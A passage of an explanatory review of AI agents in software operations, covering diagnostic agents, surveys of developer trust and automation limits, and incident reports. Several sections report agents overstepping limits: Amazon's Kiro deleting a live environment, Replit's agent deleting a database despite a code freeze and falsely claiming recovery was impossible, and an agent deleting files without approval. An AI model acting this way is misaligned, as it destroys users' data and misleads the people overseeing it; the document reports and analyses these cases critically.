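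Resolution time was a poor measure of this agent because the tickets stayed open for days. Saving an hour of diagnosis on every alarm ticket would have lowered the first phase's mean resolution time by only 1%. D'Antonio and Xie say they wanted to measure time to diagnosis, but the ticketing system didn't record it. The 232 incidents they counted are tickets, and a single failure could open several.

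The runbook grew by a third, from about 61,000 words to 82,000. A rough score for how specific its wording was fell slightly in both phases, though D'Antonio and Xie are reluctant to read much into that score. Most of the growth came before the agent began suggesting edits. The engineers then had twice as many tickets to deal with, and they may already have filled the largest gaps, so the suggestions didn't necessarily discourage them. (The text gives 28 edits for the whole study, but the weekly counts add up to 49.)

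The agent gathered information quickly, and the engineers wanted to keep it, although this comes from team discussions rather than a formal survey. The agent helped least with unfamiliar failures. When a faulty internal library caused an incident that no runbook covered, the agent retrieved a loosely related page, and the engineer on call solved the problem by intuition. Bainbridge expected automation to leave this kind of failure to people.

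### Good diagnoses and doubtful repairs

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an incident agent that the researchers built with an unnamed company. ARGUS reads the state of a Kubernetes system along with its metrics, logs and message queues, then posts a diagnosis and recommended repairs in the engineers' chat channel. Its credentials don't allow it to change anything.

In the main test, Senja and colleagues deliberately introduced ten faults into a test cluster and ran ARGUS once on each. They report that it named the correct cause all ten times. It distinguished three faults that set off the same alert for different reasons, including a program image that didn't exist and a health check that always failed. When they scored whether each diagnosis identified the specific mechanism, eight earned full marks and two earned partial marks. With only ten trials, even a perfect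 score would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%. Most of the faults were configuration errors, so the result may not carry over to an overloaded processor or a shortage of memory.

The suggested repairs scored lower, with seven earning full marks, one partial marks and two none. In one failure, ARGUS recommended general connection checks that would not have fixed the application faults it had identified. In another, it gave a command for Amazon's image registry, although the image came from a different one. Two raters scored the reports, and a practising engineer settled their disagreements. The engineer also lowered several scores that both raters had agreed on, so some of the errors were easy to miss without experience of running such a system.

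Senja and colleagues then showed sample reports to six engineers at the company. All six used the diagnosis to form a first hypothesis but questioned the suggested repairs. One said they would "fully trust it" if it left the repairs out. Some had also seen ARGUS work on real incidents. In one, it correctly reported that an image was missing but not that a clean-up policy had deleted it, because it had no access to the relevant AWS records. The report did not warn the engineer about this gap. The engineers estimated that ARGUS saved 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system and two to five minutes on routine problems.

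ARGUS's confidence label could mislead an approver. ARGUS calculates the label from the share of its queries that succeeded and the number of kinds of background material it found. Under the published rule, both partly correct diagnoses and all three flawed repairs received the top label, "Very High". The three reports with failed queries received a lower label, but their diagnoses and repairs all earned full marks. Ten cases are too few to prove a pattern, but an engineer who checked only the reports with lower labels would have missed every flawed one.

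Agents are sometimes better at repair than at diagnosis. On *SREGym* (2026), the best agents repaired 78.5% of faults, while the highest diagnosis rate was 72.6%. Those agents could try a repair and see whether it worked, which ARGUS cannot do.

### Accuracy on real incidents

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has used an agent, also called Diviner, on several thousand incidents in the systems that rank and recommend its content. The agent reads metrics, logs, configurations, recent changes and records of past incidents. It can propose a cause, the next test to run, or an update to one of its diagnostic procedures, which the procedure's owner must approve. It cannot carry out repairs. If a query times out, the agent records that it has no evidence rather than concluding that the symptom was absent.

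Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and gave a useful direction in 60%. It found the exact cause of 55% of infrastructure and network failures but only 25% of failures caused by experiments on users, partly because it lacked usable records of who had been exposed to which experiment and when. These figures exclude incidents without a reliable account of the cause. A language model scored the cases. Ghosh and colleagues had two experts check a sample of the scores but don't report how often the experts agreed with the model.

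*KRCA* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 200,000 separate services. The system correctly identified both the faulty service and the type of failure in 82% of 483 emergency incidents. But this task is easier than Diviner's because it doesn't require the mechanism behind the failure, which Ghosh and colleagues do require. "Slow database queries in the payment service" would be a full answer at Kuaishou. The Kuaishou engineers who established the true cause had probably seen KRCA's report first, which may have influenced their conclusions.

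Jiang and colleagues attributed most of KRCA's errors to services that lacked important metrics and to simultaneous failures. Benchmark designers often exclude these cases, as Bi and colleagues did, so an agent's accuracy on staged faults may overstate how well it would handle them.

Other accounts give less evidence of accuracy. *OpsAgent* (2025) describes a correct diagnosis of a full disk at Lenovo, but one selected success isn't enough to estimate an error rate. Senja and colleagues mention that another system, OpenDerisk, performs over 60,000 diagnostic runs a day, but this figure measures use rather than accuracy.

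### Agents that carry out repairs

Most published systems only give advice. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systems that use language models. Fourteen give advice based on information supplied to them, and six choose what to investigate but can't change anything. Only two can make changes, and neither has been tested in a controlled comparison in production.

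One of the two is Microsoft's Nissist, which carries out steps from troubleshooting guides when a suitable tool exists and leaves the rest to engineers. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) cites user experiments in which Nissist cut the time to mitigate simple incidents by 98.93% and hard ones by 94.85%. According to Zhao and colleagues, the user study covered 20 engineers and only five incidents. Savings that large are unlikely for failures that no guide describes.

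*Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (2026) describes an agent that needs no approval to act. It manages a cluster running Elasticsearch, a search database. In one incident, an outage had already lasted 18 hours. The agent found that another program's files had filled the disks, judged the files to be stale and deleted about 350 gigabytes of them. The database's programs were running again within minutes. The agent then found 109 indexes (collections of records) with no valid copy of their data, and deleted and recreated them.

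The diagnosis was impressive, but a mistake in either deletion could have been permanent. If the other program still needed its files, the agent would have caused a second outage while fixing the first. A recreated index also starts out empty, so the cluster's return to a healthy status doesn't mean the data was recovered. Under the sign-off rule, the possible loss was large, and waiting a few minutes for approval would have added little to an outage that had already lasted 18 hours.

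### When the diagnosis is wrong

Ghosh and colleagues warn that a plausible but unsupported diagnosis can divert engineers and delay recovery, but they did not measure how often this happened. Jiang and colleagues explain why KRCA got roughly 87 incidents wrong, but do not report how long engineers spent following those diagnoses.

The missing figure matters because the time lost in unhelpful cases could cancel out the time Diviner saves. Suppose Diviner saves 20 minutes in each of the 60% of cases where it gives a useful direction, an average saving of 12 minutes per incident. If engineers lost 30 minutes in each of the other 40%, the average loss would also be 12 minutes. The real loss may be far smaller, since in some of those cases Diviner reports that it hasn't found the cause, which an engineer can ignore with little delay. Ghosh and colleagues don't separate those cases from the wrong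 answers.

A correct diagnosis can also arrive too late. In about 100 recent incidents, Diviner took a median of seven minutes to produce a useful hypothesis, and Ghosh and colleagues accept that an experienced engineer may be faster on a familiar failure. Meta now starts Diviner when earlier warning signs appear, before an incident opens, so its results are typically available about half an hour sooner.

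### Why resolution times mislead

Both companies report large time savings. At Kuaishou, the average time to find the root cause fell from about 52 minutes to 11.8 after the company introduced KRCA. The earlier average covers 2024 to October 2025 and the later one covers the following six months, so the difference could also reflect changes in staffing, monitoring or the kinds of failure. Neither average includes repair time.

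At Meta, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter for incidents in which teams with their own diagnostic procedures used Diviner. For teams without such procedures, the reduction was 0% to 10%. The procedures may make Diviner more useful, but writing them may also have helped the engineers directly, and teams whose failures recur have more reason to write them. Ghosh and colleagues present the result as an association, not proof of cause.

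Differences in the mix of incidents could produce a gap of this size. At Meta, typical mitigation times differ more than tenfold between causes. Suppose undoing a bad change takes 20 minutes and repairing damaged data takes 200. If bad changes cause 70% of the incidents handled with an agent and damaged data causes the rest, those incidents average 74 minutes. If the shares are reversed for incidents handled without an agent, the average is 146 minutes. The average with an agent is 49% lower, even though the agent has not shortened any incident.

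A good agent can raise MTTR. Suppose a team has 80 minor incidents of ten minutes each and 20 major ones of two hours each, for a mean of 32 minutes. If an agent prevents all the minor ones, the mean rises to 120 minutes, even though users face less disruption and engineers lose less sleep. Earlier detection has a similar effect, because the measured time starts sooner. A team that judged an agent by MTTR alone might therefore drop one that was working well.

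Resolution times also vary so much that small studies can't detect modest gains. Suppose a typical incident lasts an hour and about two-thirds last between 13 minutes and four and a half hours. A trial would need about 700 incidents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in typical duration. Collecting them would take about two years at the rate of D'Antonio and Xie's team. Detecting a halving would take only about 75 in each group, so a large company could test claims like Meta's and Kuaishou's fairly quickly.

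### Designing a sound trial

The existing accounts leave out the harm caused by wrong diagnoses. A company could measure it by running its agent on every incident and randomly choosing whether the on-call engineer sees the diagnosis immediately or 20 minutes later. Researchers could then pick out the incidents the agent got wrong and compare recovery times between engineers who saw the diagnosis immediately and those who saw it later.

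The people who establish the true cause should do so without first seeing the agent's answer. All the tickets from one failure should go into the same group. Engineers need a way to request the agent's diagnosis early in a severe incident. The analysis should keep that incident in its original group, or the hardest cases would all end up in one group. Engineers might also apply what they learn from the agent's reports when they work without it. Randomising whole teams would reduce this problem but require many more incidents.

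Studies should mainly measure the time to a correct diagnosis, the time until users can work normally again, and the number of requests that fail before then. For agents that make changes, Zhao and colleagues also recommend measuring side effects and how often somebody has to undo a repair. They recommend reporting how many incidents the agent declined or passed to a person, because an agent can look more accurate by attempting only the easy ones.

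Zhao and colleagues found only one system with a controlled comparison of this kind in production. The system, Narya, predates language-model agents. It predicts failures and tries to prevent them by choosing from a short list of permitted actions. Its operators compared outcomes over 15 months, which was possible partly because the short list limited the damage from a wrong choice and let them measure the result of each action automatically.

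## What developers and managers report

Only a few companies have opened their review and incident records to researchers. Surveys reach thousands of other workplaces. Researchers can also use them to ask people which decisions they would hand over to AI, information that logs don't contain. But most of the answers are impressions, and people who respond to surveys about AI may have stronger views on it than people who don't.

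### Faster but less stable delivery

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals between 13 June and 21 July 2025. Nine in ten used AI at work, for a median of two hours on their most recent working day. Among people who did each kind of task, 71% used AI to write new code, about 56% for code review and about 54% for planning. But 61% had never used it in "agent mode", in which AI works in the background and may change code without direct oversight. The results therefore mostly describe chat assistants and code completion, and may not hold for teams whose agents now write whole pull requests.

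DORA compared people with similar traits, environments and working processes who had adopted AI to different degrees. Those with higher adoption reported higher throughput, which DORA measures by how often a team deploys changes, how long each change takes to reach users and how quickly the team recovers from a failed deployment. They also reported higher delivery instability, which DORA measures by asking respondents to estimate what share of their deployments needed immediate repair and what share were unplanned fixes for bugs that users had encountered.

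Because these are shares, releasing more doesn't by itself raise instability. When throughput and instability both rise, the number of failures grows faster than either. If the online shop goes from 100 deployments a month, of which 10% fail, to 120, of which 12% fail, deployments rise by 20% but failures rise by 44%, from 10 to about 14. The real differences may be smaller than in this example. DORA's chart of effects runs only to about 0.2 standard deviations, which would move a typical respondent from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

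In 2024, DORA estimated that every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% reduction in throughput and a 7.2% increase in instability. In 2025, adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. DORA redesigned its measure of adoption in 2025, so the sizes of these associations aren't comparable between the two years, and the new measure could explain some of the reversal in throughput.

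DORA thinks people and organisations have learned to use AI better, but says it can't tell from its data why this improved throughput and not stability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he had expected throughput to improve first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. If he is right, instability should fall in a later survey.

DORA's summary states that AI "increases" instability, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish that. A team with an unstable system may turn to AI to cope with repairs, or a company in a hurry may adopt AI and cut back on testing in the same quarter. DORA can adjust only for the differences it recorded.

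The favourable results may also partly reflect enthusiasm for AI. DORA's adoption score combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it and how far they trust its output, so enthusiasts will score high, and they may also rate their own work more favourably. Of the respondents, 59% thought AI had improved their code and only 10% thought it had made it worse, but such impressions can be wrong. DORA itself cites a study by the research organisation METR in which AI slowed developers by 19% while they believed it had made them 20% more efficient. Enthusiasm is a poor explanation for the instability result, however, because optimists would probably report fewer failures. That result is therefore somewhat harder to dismiss than the favourable ones.

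DORA found no sign that instability did less harm among people with higher AI adoption, although some engineers argue that it matters less now because AI helps them repair faults so quickly. Instability still went with worse product performance and more burnout. Nearly 40% of respondents belonged to two groups that combined high throughput with low instability, so a team doesn't have to accept instability to get high throughput.

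The 2025 survey still appears to be DORA's latest. In 2026 DORA published a report on the return on investment from AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), it describes a dip in productivity for one to three months before output climbs. @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the causes DORA gives for the dip: teams need time to learn the tools, developers need time to check much more code, and testing and approval become bottlenecks. Teams should get past the learning, but the time needed for checking depends on how much code the AI writes and may keep growing after everyone has learned to use the tool.

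### Two figures that DORA did not produce

Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported that developers who use AI merge 98% more pull requests and that reviews take 91% longer. Some summaries wrongly credit DORA with both figures. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* presents the 98% as the company's own result, which it based on telemetry (data that software tools record automatically) and published two months before DORA's report.

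Attributing all the figures to DORA also hides a disagreement between the two sources. Faros AI found that individuals produced more but that their organisations' delivery measures stayed flat, while DORA's respondents reported higher throughput. Respondents may overestimate how much faster their teams deliver, or the two groups of companies may differ.

### Where developers would give up control

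Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed developers at Microsoft, asking where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models then rated 1,535 answers from 448 developers on the five-level scale of automation, giving each answer the highest level the developer would tolerate. Two researchers re-coded a sample, and their ratings closely matched the models'.

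In 74% of the answers, developers accepted level 3 at most, where AI's work takes effect only after a person approves it. Another 10% accepted level 4, where a person can only veto, and 16% accepted level 5, full automation. Short written answers are hard to sort reliably into these levels. One answer classed as level 5 describes tests that even a manager could specify, after which "AI handles it". The developer may have wanted no human check, or may not have thought to mention one.

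Developers' limits on automation varied with the kind of work. If half of developers would go beyond a certain level of automation for programming, the last column below gives the share of similar developers who would go beyond it for other work. These shares are calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Kind of work | Median limit | Share who would go further |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Level 3 | 50% |
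| Code review, testing and security | Level 3 | 63% |
| Deployment, monitoring and customer support | Level 3 | 44% (difference not significant) |
| Planning and system design | Level 2 | 30% |
| Mentoring, communication, learning and documentation | Level 2 | 25% |

At level 2, AI only makes suggestions. Many developers kept it at that level for planning because a planning mistake can derail a whole project and is hard to reverse.

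Choudhuri and colleagues estimated the 63% for a whole category, which combines tasks that developers treated very differently. It does not mean that most developers would let AI approve pull requests. They readily handed over test generation and security scans, but wanted to keep the final say over code review and over which tests to run. One developer would be happy for AI to take over code review "if it's capable", but only with a mandatory human review afterwards. The estimate also fits the raw figures poorly. The model puts this category above every other, but 26% of answers in it went beyond level 3, the same as the average for all work. Adjusting for differences between the developers might account for this, but Choudhuri and colleagues don't discuss it.

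### Accountability, identity and demanding work

Developers also rated each task by how accountable they felt for it, how much they identified with it and how much mental effort it took. Those who felt more accountable were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. If half of developers would allow it, the share falls to about 45% among those who feel one standard deviation more accountable. One developer said that approving a change "puts my name on it". But accountability made no significant difference to whether developers would give up sign-off once AI was producing the work.

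Developers gave up required sign-off in about 26% of answers. Based on the published odds ratios, that share would be roughly 22% for tasks they identified with one standard deviation more strongly and 30% for tasks they found one standard deviation more demanding.

The result for demand is worrying because demanding work may be the hardest to check. A reviewer who hasn't worked through how two simultaneous purchases could spend the same gift card is less likely to notice an agent's mistake in handling them. The CRBugBench results on long changes suggest that agents also have trouble with such work.

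However, the evidence for this pattern is thin. Demand had no significant effect on the overall level of automation people accepted, only on whether they gave up sign-off. It is also unclear what people meant by demand. Choudhuri and colleagues define it as mental effort, but the developer they quote to explain the result complains that there is "simply too much work to do". Handing over many simple chores is much less risky than handing over a hard problem, and a single rating can't distinguish between them. Choudhuri and colleagues recommend that companies measure the amount of work and its difficulty separately, so that deadlines don't displace the difficult work people learn from.

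What people do may also differ from what they report. DORA describes an eye-tracking study at the University of California, Berkeley, in which student programmers used AI for mechanical tasks but largely ignored it when they had to interpret difficult code. They gave the AI chat less than 1% of their visual attention during the interpretive work, compared with nearly 19% during the mechanical work. The students did two short tasks and did not have a backlog of other work.

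The kind of work, the ratings, and people's experience and attitudes together explained about 7% of the variation in how much automation developers accepted. Adding consistent differences between individuals raised that to 49%. Developers who were comfortable with risk, or had used AI more, were more willing to give up sign-off, while years of building software made no significant difference. So if a company leaves the choice to each developer, the same change to the payment code might get a careful human check or none, depending on who is working on it.

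The 448 developers also all worked at one company that strongly promotes AI, and they are a small and possibly unusual part of the 8,000 whom Choudhuri and colleagues invited. The researchers excluded another 412 people who replied because their written answers had too little content. Above all, the survey measured what people would accept, not how well AI does any of these tasks or how often people catch its mistakes, so it is no evidence that the accepted level is safe.

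### Distrust does not always lead to checking

In DORA's survey, 4% of respondents trusted the quality of AI output a great deal, 20% a lot, 46% somewhat, 23% a little and 7% not at all. DORA summarises this as 70% having some confidence in it, though 96% chose an answer below "a great deal".

Sonar, which sells tools that check code for faults, surveyed about 1,100 developers and reported that 96% did not fully trust AI-written code, while only 48% always checked it before committing it (recording it in the code's history). Sonar's summary is more negative than the other survey's, but the two surveys may have found much the same attitude.

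Sonar's figure on checking is more informative than its figure on trust. Some of the 52% who didn't report always checking may read everything except trivial edits. But people tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share who always check could well be below 48%. An author's failure to check matters most when no colleague reviews the code afterwards, as often happened at the company that He and colleagues followed.

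Managers can be more confident than their own records justify. In a survey of 820 people, more than half of them top executives, Perforce (2026) found that 77% had confidence in AI outputs but only 39% had full automated audit trails, the records that would let them trace what an AI system did. Perforce sells tools for building and releasing software. (Its "State of DevOps Report" has a name that DORA used for its own annual report until 2025, and the two are easy to confuse.)

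Checking and correcting AI output now takes up a noticeable part of the working week. Atlassian, which sells software for planning work and sharing documents, surveyed 1,155 developers and 405 technology leaders in 2026. According to IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian*, 65% of the developers spend time correcting AI output that missed its goal, and 49% spend at least four hours a week managing AI tools. Among leaders, the figures were 72% and 57%. Reviewing or managing AI-written code was a source of friction for 29% of respondents.

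InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in the same Atlassian survey, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Time spent managing and correcting AI could explain part of this drop. But developers may also have stopped comparing themselves with how they worked before AI, or a different mix of people may have answered. Even so, 87% still said that AI helped them deliver faster. Atlassian warns that its results are perceptions and that the correlations in them don't prove causes.

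Some of the AI use in these surveys may have been unnecessary, and so not worth checking. Atlassian found that 60% of developers thought their organisation treated AI use as a sign of productivity, and 41% sometimes used AI more than necessary because they felt it was expected. Only 42% of leaders said they had measures that could distinguish real benefits from activity. A company that rewards AI use in this way gives its reviewers more code to check without necessarily getting more useful software.

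All three companies sell products that their results make more attractive. Sonar reports a lack of checking and sells automated checks. Atlassian's respondents named searching for information as their biggest source of friction, and Atlassian sells tools for storing and finding it. Perforce concludes that organisations with mature release practices succeed with AI. DORA belongs to Google Cloud, which sells AI services, though its finding on instability does little to help Google sell them. These interests can affect which questions a company asks and which results it puts in the headline, but they don't make the answers false.

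Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, warns its clients about "human in the loop theater", where approval is a ritual instead of a real check. It advises teams to work out how much they can review before adding more agents. Thoughtworks bases the warning on its consultants' experience and gives no count of how often this happens.

### Does reviewing AI code weaken reviewers or train them?

Developers' doubts about AI go beyond wrong code. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, lists loss of skill among the barriers to trust, along with job losses and malicious use. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that if AI takes over entry-level work, junior developers will never develop the judgement they need to supervise it, and suggest that companies keep some of that work for them as practice. This is their interpretation, based on theories of work, as their survey did not test skill.

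In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how such a loss might happen. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads by practitioners, randomly sampled 3,100 relevant ones from 2025 and 2026, and used language models to label the arguments in them. They then used these labels to build a diagram, largely by hand, of 26 factors and 67 links between them, such as how the number of changes affects the attention each change gets.

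Less careful code review reinforces itself. Agents produce more code, so reviewers read each change less closely and therefore learn less about the codebase and about how to review. They also spend less time programming, and many practitioners think people need to write code to be able to judge it. Weaker skills and less knowledge of the code make their next reviews worse, and the team can end up approving code that nobody understands.

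Other practitioners think reviewing AI-written code builds skill. One writes that it "develops a critical eye for subtle bugs". Reviewers who distrust polished code read it more closely, and this practice may make them better at spotting faults. AI can also deal with routine faults, which leaves people more time for design.

An example with invented numbers shows how either could happen. A reviewer has ten hours a week for reviews and needs 30 minutes to understand a pull request, so she can review 20 properly. When her weekly load doubles from 20 to 40, she skims half of them. If the skimmed code makes later changes harder to follow, each might take her 40 minutes, and she would properly understand only 15 of the next 40. But if practice with AI-written code cuts her time to 20 minutes, she would understand 30. Both outcomes are consistent with people learning from careful reading. The dispute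 is partly about whether a reviewer with 40 pull requests still reads carefully enough to learn.

Agarwal and colleagues count the help a reviewer gets from AI as part of reviewer skill, because it lets the same person find more defects or work faster. That would benefit the team, but it doesn't show that the reviewer would do better without the AI. In the experiment with the Trio library, people who had an assistant learned less than those who worked without one, which is a reason to distinguish performance with AI from the reviewer's own skill. Agarwal and colleagues also note that even an attentive reviewer may lose track of how the code works if they look only at the design and leave the details to AI.

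Agarwal and colleagues propose all this as a theory they have not validated. The number of documents shows how widely people have discussed these ideas, but it is weak evidence that they are true. Early adopters and companies with something to sell write more than others, and AI may have written some of the documents.

In Agarwal and colleagues' GitHub data, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. A simple version of the loop would instead predict a steady decline in oversight. Much of the review was not independent, though. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. For 21.5% of human-written ones, only the author had examined the code. Agarwal and colleagues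 found that whether agents' code appears to get more or less independent review than human code depends on whether the developer who requested it counts as a reviewer or as the author.

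## Incident reports and the rules that followed

Public information about the best-known software failures involving AI has come mostly from journalists quoting employees or internal documents, followed by the company's denial. The reports and the denials often agree on more than they appear to.

### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in part of mainland China lost the use of Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending, for 13 hours. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (Financial Times, March 2026) summarises the newspaper's earlier account, which relied on employees. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the set of servers and settings that a program runs on. This is a normal way to fix a test system that nobody else uses, but in a live system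 it stops the service until the replacement works.

Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error and not AI.

| | Employees, through the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped working | A cost calculator, for 13 hours | Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
| What Kiro did | Deleted and recreated the environment | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Why it could do so | Engineers let it work without intervention | An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
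| A second AWS outage linked to AI | Yes | No second event affected AWS |

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement doesn't address the reported deletion. The disagreement about a second outage may be partly about definitions, because Amazon also told the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

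The remaining claims are compatible, because deleting the environment required both the agent's action and the permission to do it. Describing the outage as "AI error or user error" leaves out several decisions that people made beforehand. Somebody gave the engineer's role more access than intended, and Kiro apparently used that access instead of having narrower permissions of its own. According to Particle's *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*, Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default. If so, somebody either approved the action or had changed the default. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access (access to live systems) only after the outage, so a second person probably didn't have to approve the action.

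A different decision at any of these points might have prevented the outage, even with the same plan from Kiro. Blaming the user holds one engineer responsible for the whole sequence, while blaming the AI implies that a better model would solve the problem. A better model with the same access could still do the same damage when it made a mistake.

Whether the new peer review would prevent a repeat depends on what the peer reviews. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A colleague who reviews each action would see the plan to delete a live environment, while one who reviews a request for access might notice that the role is too broad but has to decide before anyone knows what the agent will do with it.

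### Outages at Amazon's online shop

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents that hit Amazon's retail website within a week in early March 2026. During the longest, customers couldn't check out or see prices for nearly six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to an erroneous "software code deployment".

A briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and somebody had removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Whoever removed it may have been trying to conceal it, or may have been cutting a claim that the evidence didn't support.

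Amazon answered that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. The note covered a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's reply covered outages in a single week. The note was also about AI-assisted changes, which could include code that a person wrote on an AI tool's advice. If an agent's code had caused an outage in November, both the note and Amazon's reply could be accurate. Neither establishes that this happened.

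The wiki incident is a clear error of commission, and a rule about AI-written code would not have caught it because no AI-written code was involved. A second reviewer would have helped only if they knew the advice was wrong, and one who consulted the same wiki might have approved the change. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance, which deals with that page but not with other pages that go out of date. If the tool had shown which page it relied on and when that page was last edited, the engineer would at least have had a reason to check the advice.

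### The disputed sign-off rule

The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who called the meeting, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. The copy of the article on the discussion site SoylentNews (2026) has "will now require", but another copy has only "require", which leaves open whether the rule was new. Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its initial assertions, and this may be one of them.

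Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false. According to Rogelberg (2026), the company says junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for changes made with these tools. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* had already reported as fact a new approval requirement specifically for AI output, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* had presented the rule as a lesson for other companies.

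Amazon seems to have tightened review in some form. According to internal documents that CNBC obtained, Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 "Tier-1" systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers working on them had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it.

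As NDTV describes it, the reset applied to particular systems, whatever tools the engineers used. Amazon could therefore have imposed it and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI users. The reset would also be easier to enforce than a rule for AI users, because Amazon knows which systems are in Tier 1 but can't always know which changes began with advice from a chatbot.

There appears to be no evidence that either measure worked. Amazon doesn't seem to have published incident counts from before and after the reset, and even those would be hard to interpret. Suppose a company averages one severe incident a week, and the incidents are independent. It would have a week with four or more about once a year by chance. If managers introduced a new rule after that week, incidents would probably become less frequent whether or not the rule had any effect.

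A count of extra reviews wouldn't answer the question either, because two recorded reviews show that engineers followed the rule but not whether either reviewer found anything. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo in which senior engineers call counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. The engineers add that these counts have correlated well with useful results so far, but could do harm if managers turn them into targets.

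### A deleted database and an unnoticed bill

TechTarget mentions another early adopter's trouble with a coding agent, from the software company Replit. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, said publicly in July 2025 that the agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent then told him that he couldn't recover the data, but a rollback restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate development databases from live ones and to add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code.

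Lemkin's and Masad's first-hand accounts are not full postmortems, but they illustrate the difference between an instruction and a permission. Lemkin's code freeze was an instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had the credentials to delete the data. Separate databases limit what an agent can destroy even if it ignores every instruction. The agent's wrong advice about recovery could have made a temporary loss permanent. During an incident, somebody should check an agent's claim that a repair is impossible, especially if that agent caused the damage.

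An agent can also run up large costs without breaking anything. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that an AI coding project at Amazon cost $1.8 million and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. That is about $12,000 a day. A spending limit on each agent would detect a problem like this, but alerts on error rates would not, because the running service can be healthy while the agent overspends.

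### Large outages without AI agents

PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* (2026) makes clear that AI coding tools did not cause the AWS outage of October 2025, which disrupted Fortnite, Reddit and many other services. The outage began in DynamoDB, an AWS database service. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book, and AWS had automated updates to DynamoDB's entries.

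The fault was a race condition, where the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. One copy of the updating program fell far behind. It had checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but by the time it acted, another copy had installed a later list. The slow copy overwrote that list with its old one. The other copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left DynamoDB in that region with no addresses. The automation couldn't repair this state, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

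As in the Cost Explorer case, a program had permission to delete something that a live service depended on, though no language model was involved here. Its check was also out of date by the time it acted. Code approvals can become out of date too if the code changes afterwards, which is why GitHub cancels Copilot's approval when new commits arrive.

Microsoft had a far larger outage in November 2026. Exchange Online, its email service, was down worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Microsoft traced the main defect to a July update to its gateway servers, which direct network traffic. The defect stayed dormant until newer servers with more processor cores increased the load.

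About 15 hours before the outage, the Teams chat service made a routine switch back to the main gateway, which added traffic. International Business Times' *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that about 14% of server capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the others and overloaded them too. Barriers meant to confine a failure to one group of servers failed, and at the worst point more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive.

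Microsoft called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents" in a statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *'Recovery Is Underway'* (2026). In an opinion column, *Microsoft discovers AI can't keep the email going*, Gongloff (2026) nevertheless connects the outage with Microsoft's job cuts and its use of AI to write at least 30% of its new code. He concedes that it's "impossible to say" whether the departed staff would have prevented or shortened the outage. The 30% figure doesn't show whether AI contributed to the defect, because it covers all of Microsoft's new code and the defect came from one update. Microsoft's preliminary findings explain how the update failed under load, but not how engineers wrote or reviewed it.

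Both conventional failures did much more damage than the Cost Explorer outage. But companies have so far put conventional automation in charge of far more, so the difference in damage isn't evidence that agents are safer.

### Why cases can't give a failure rate

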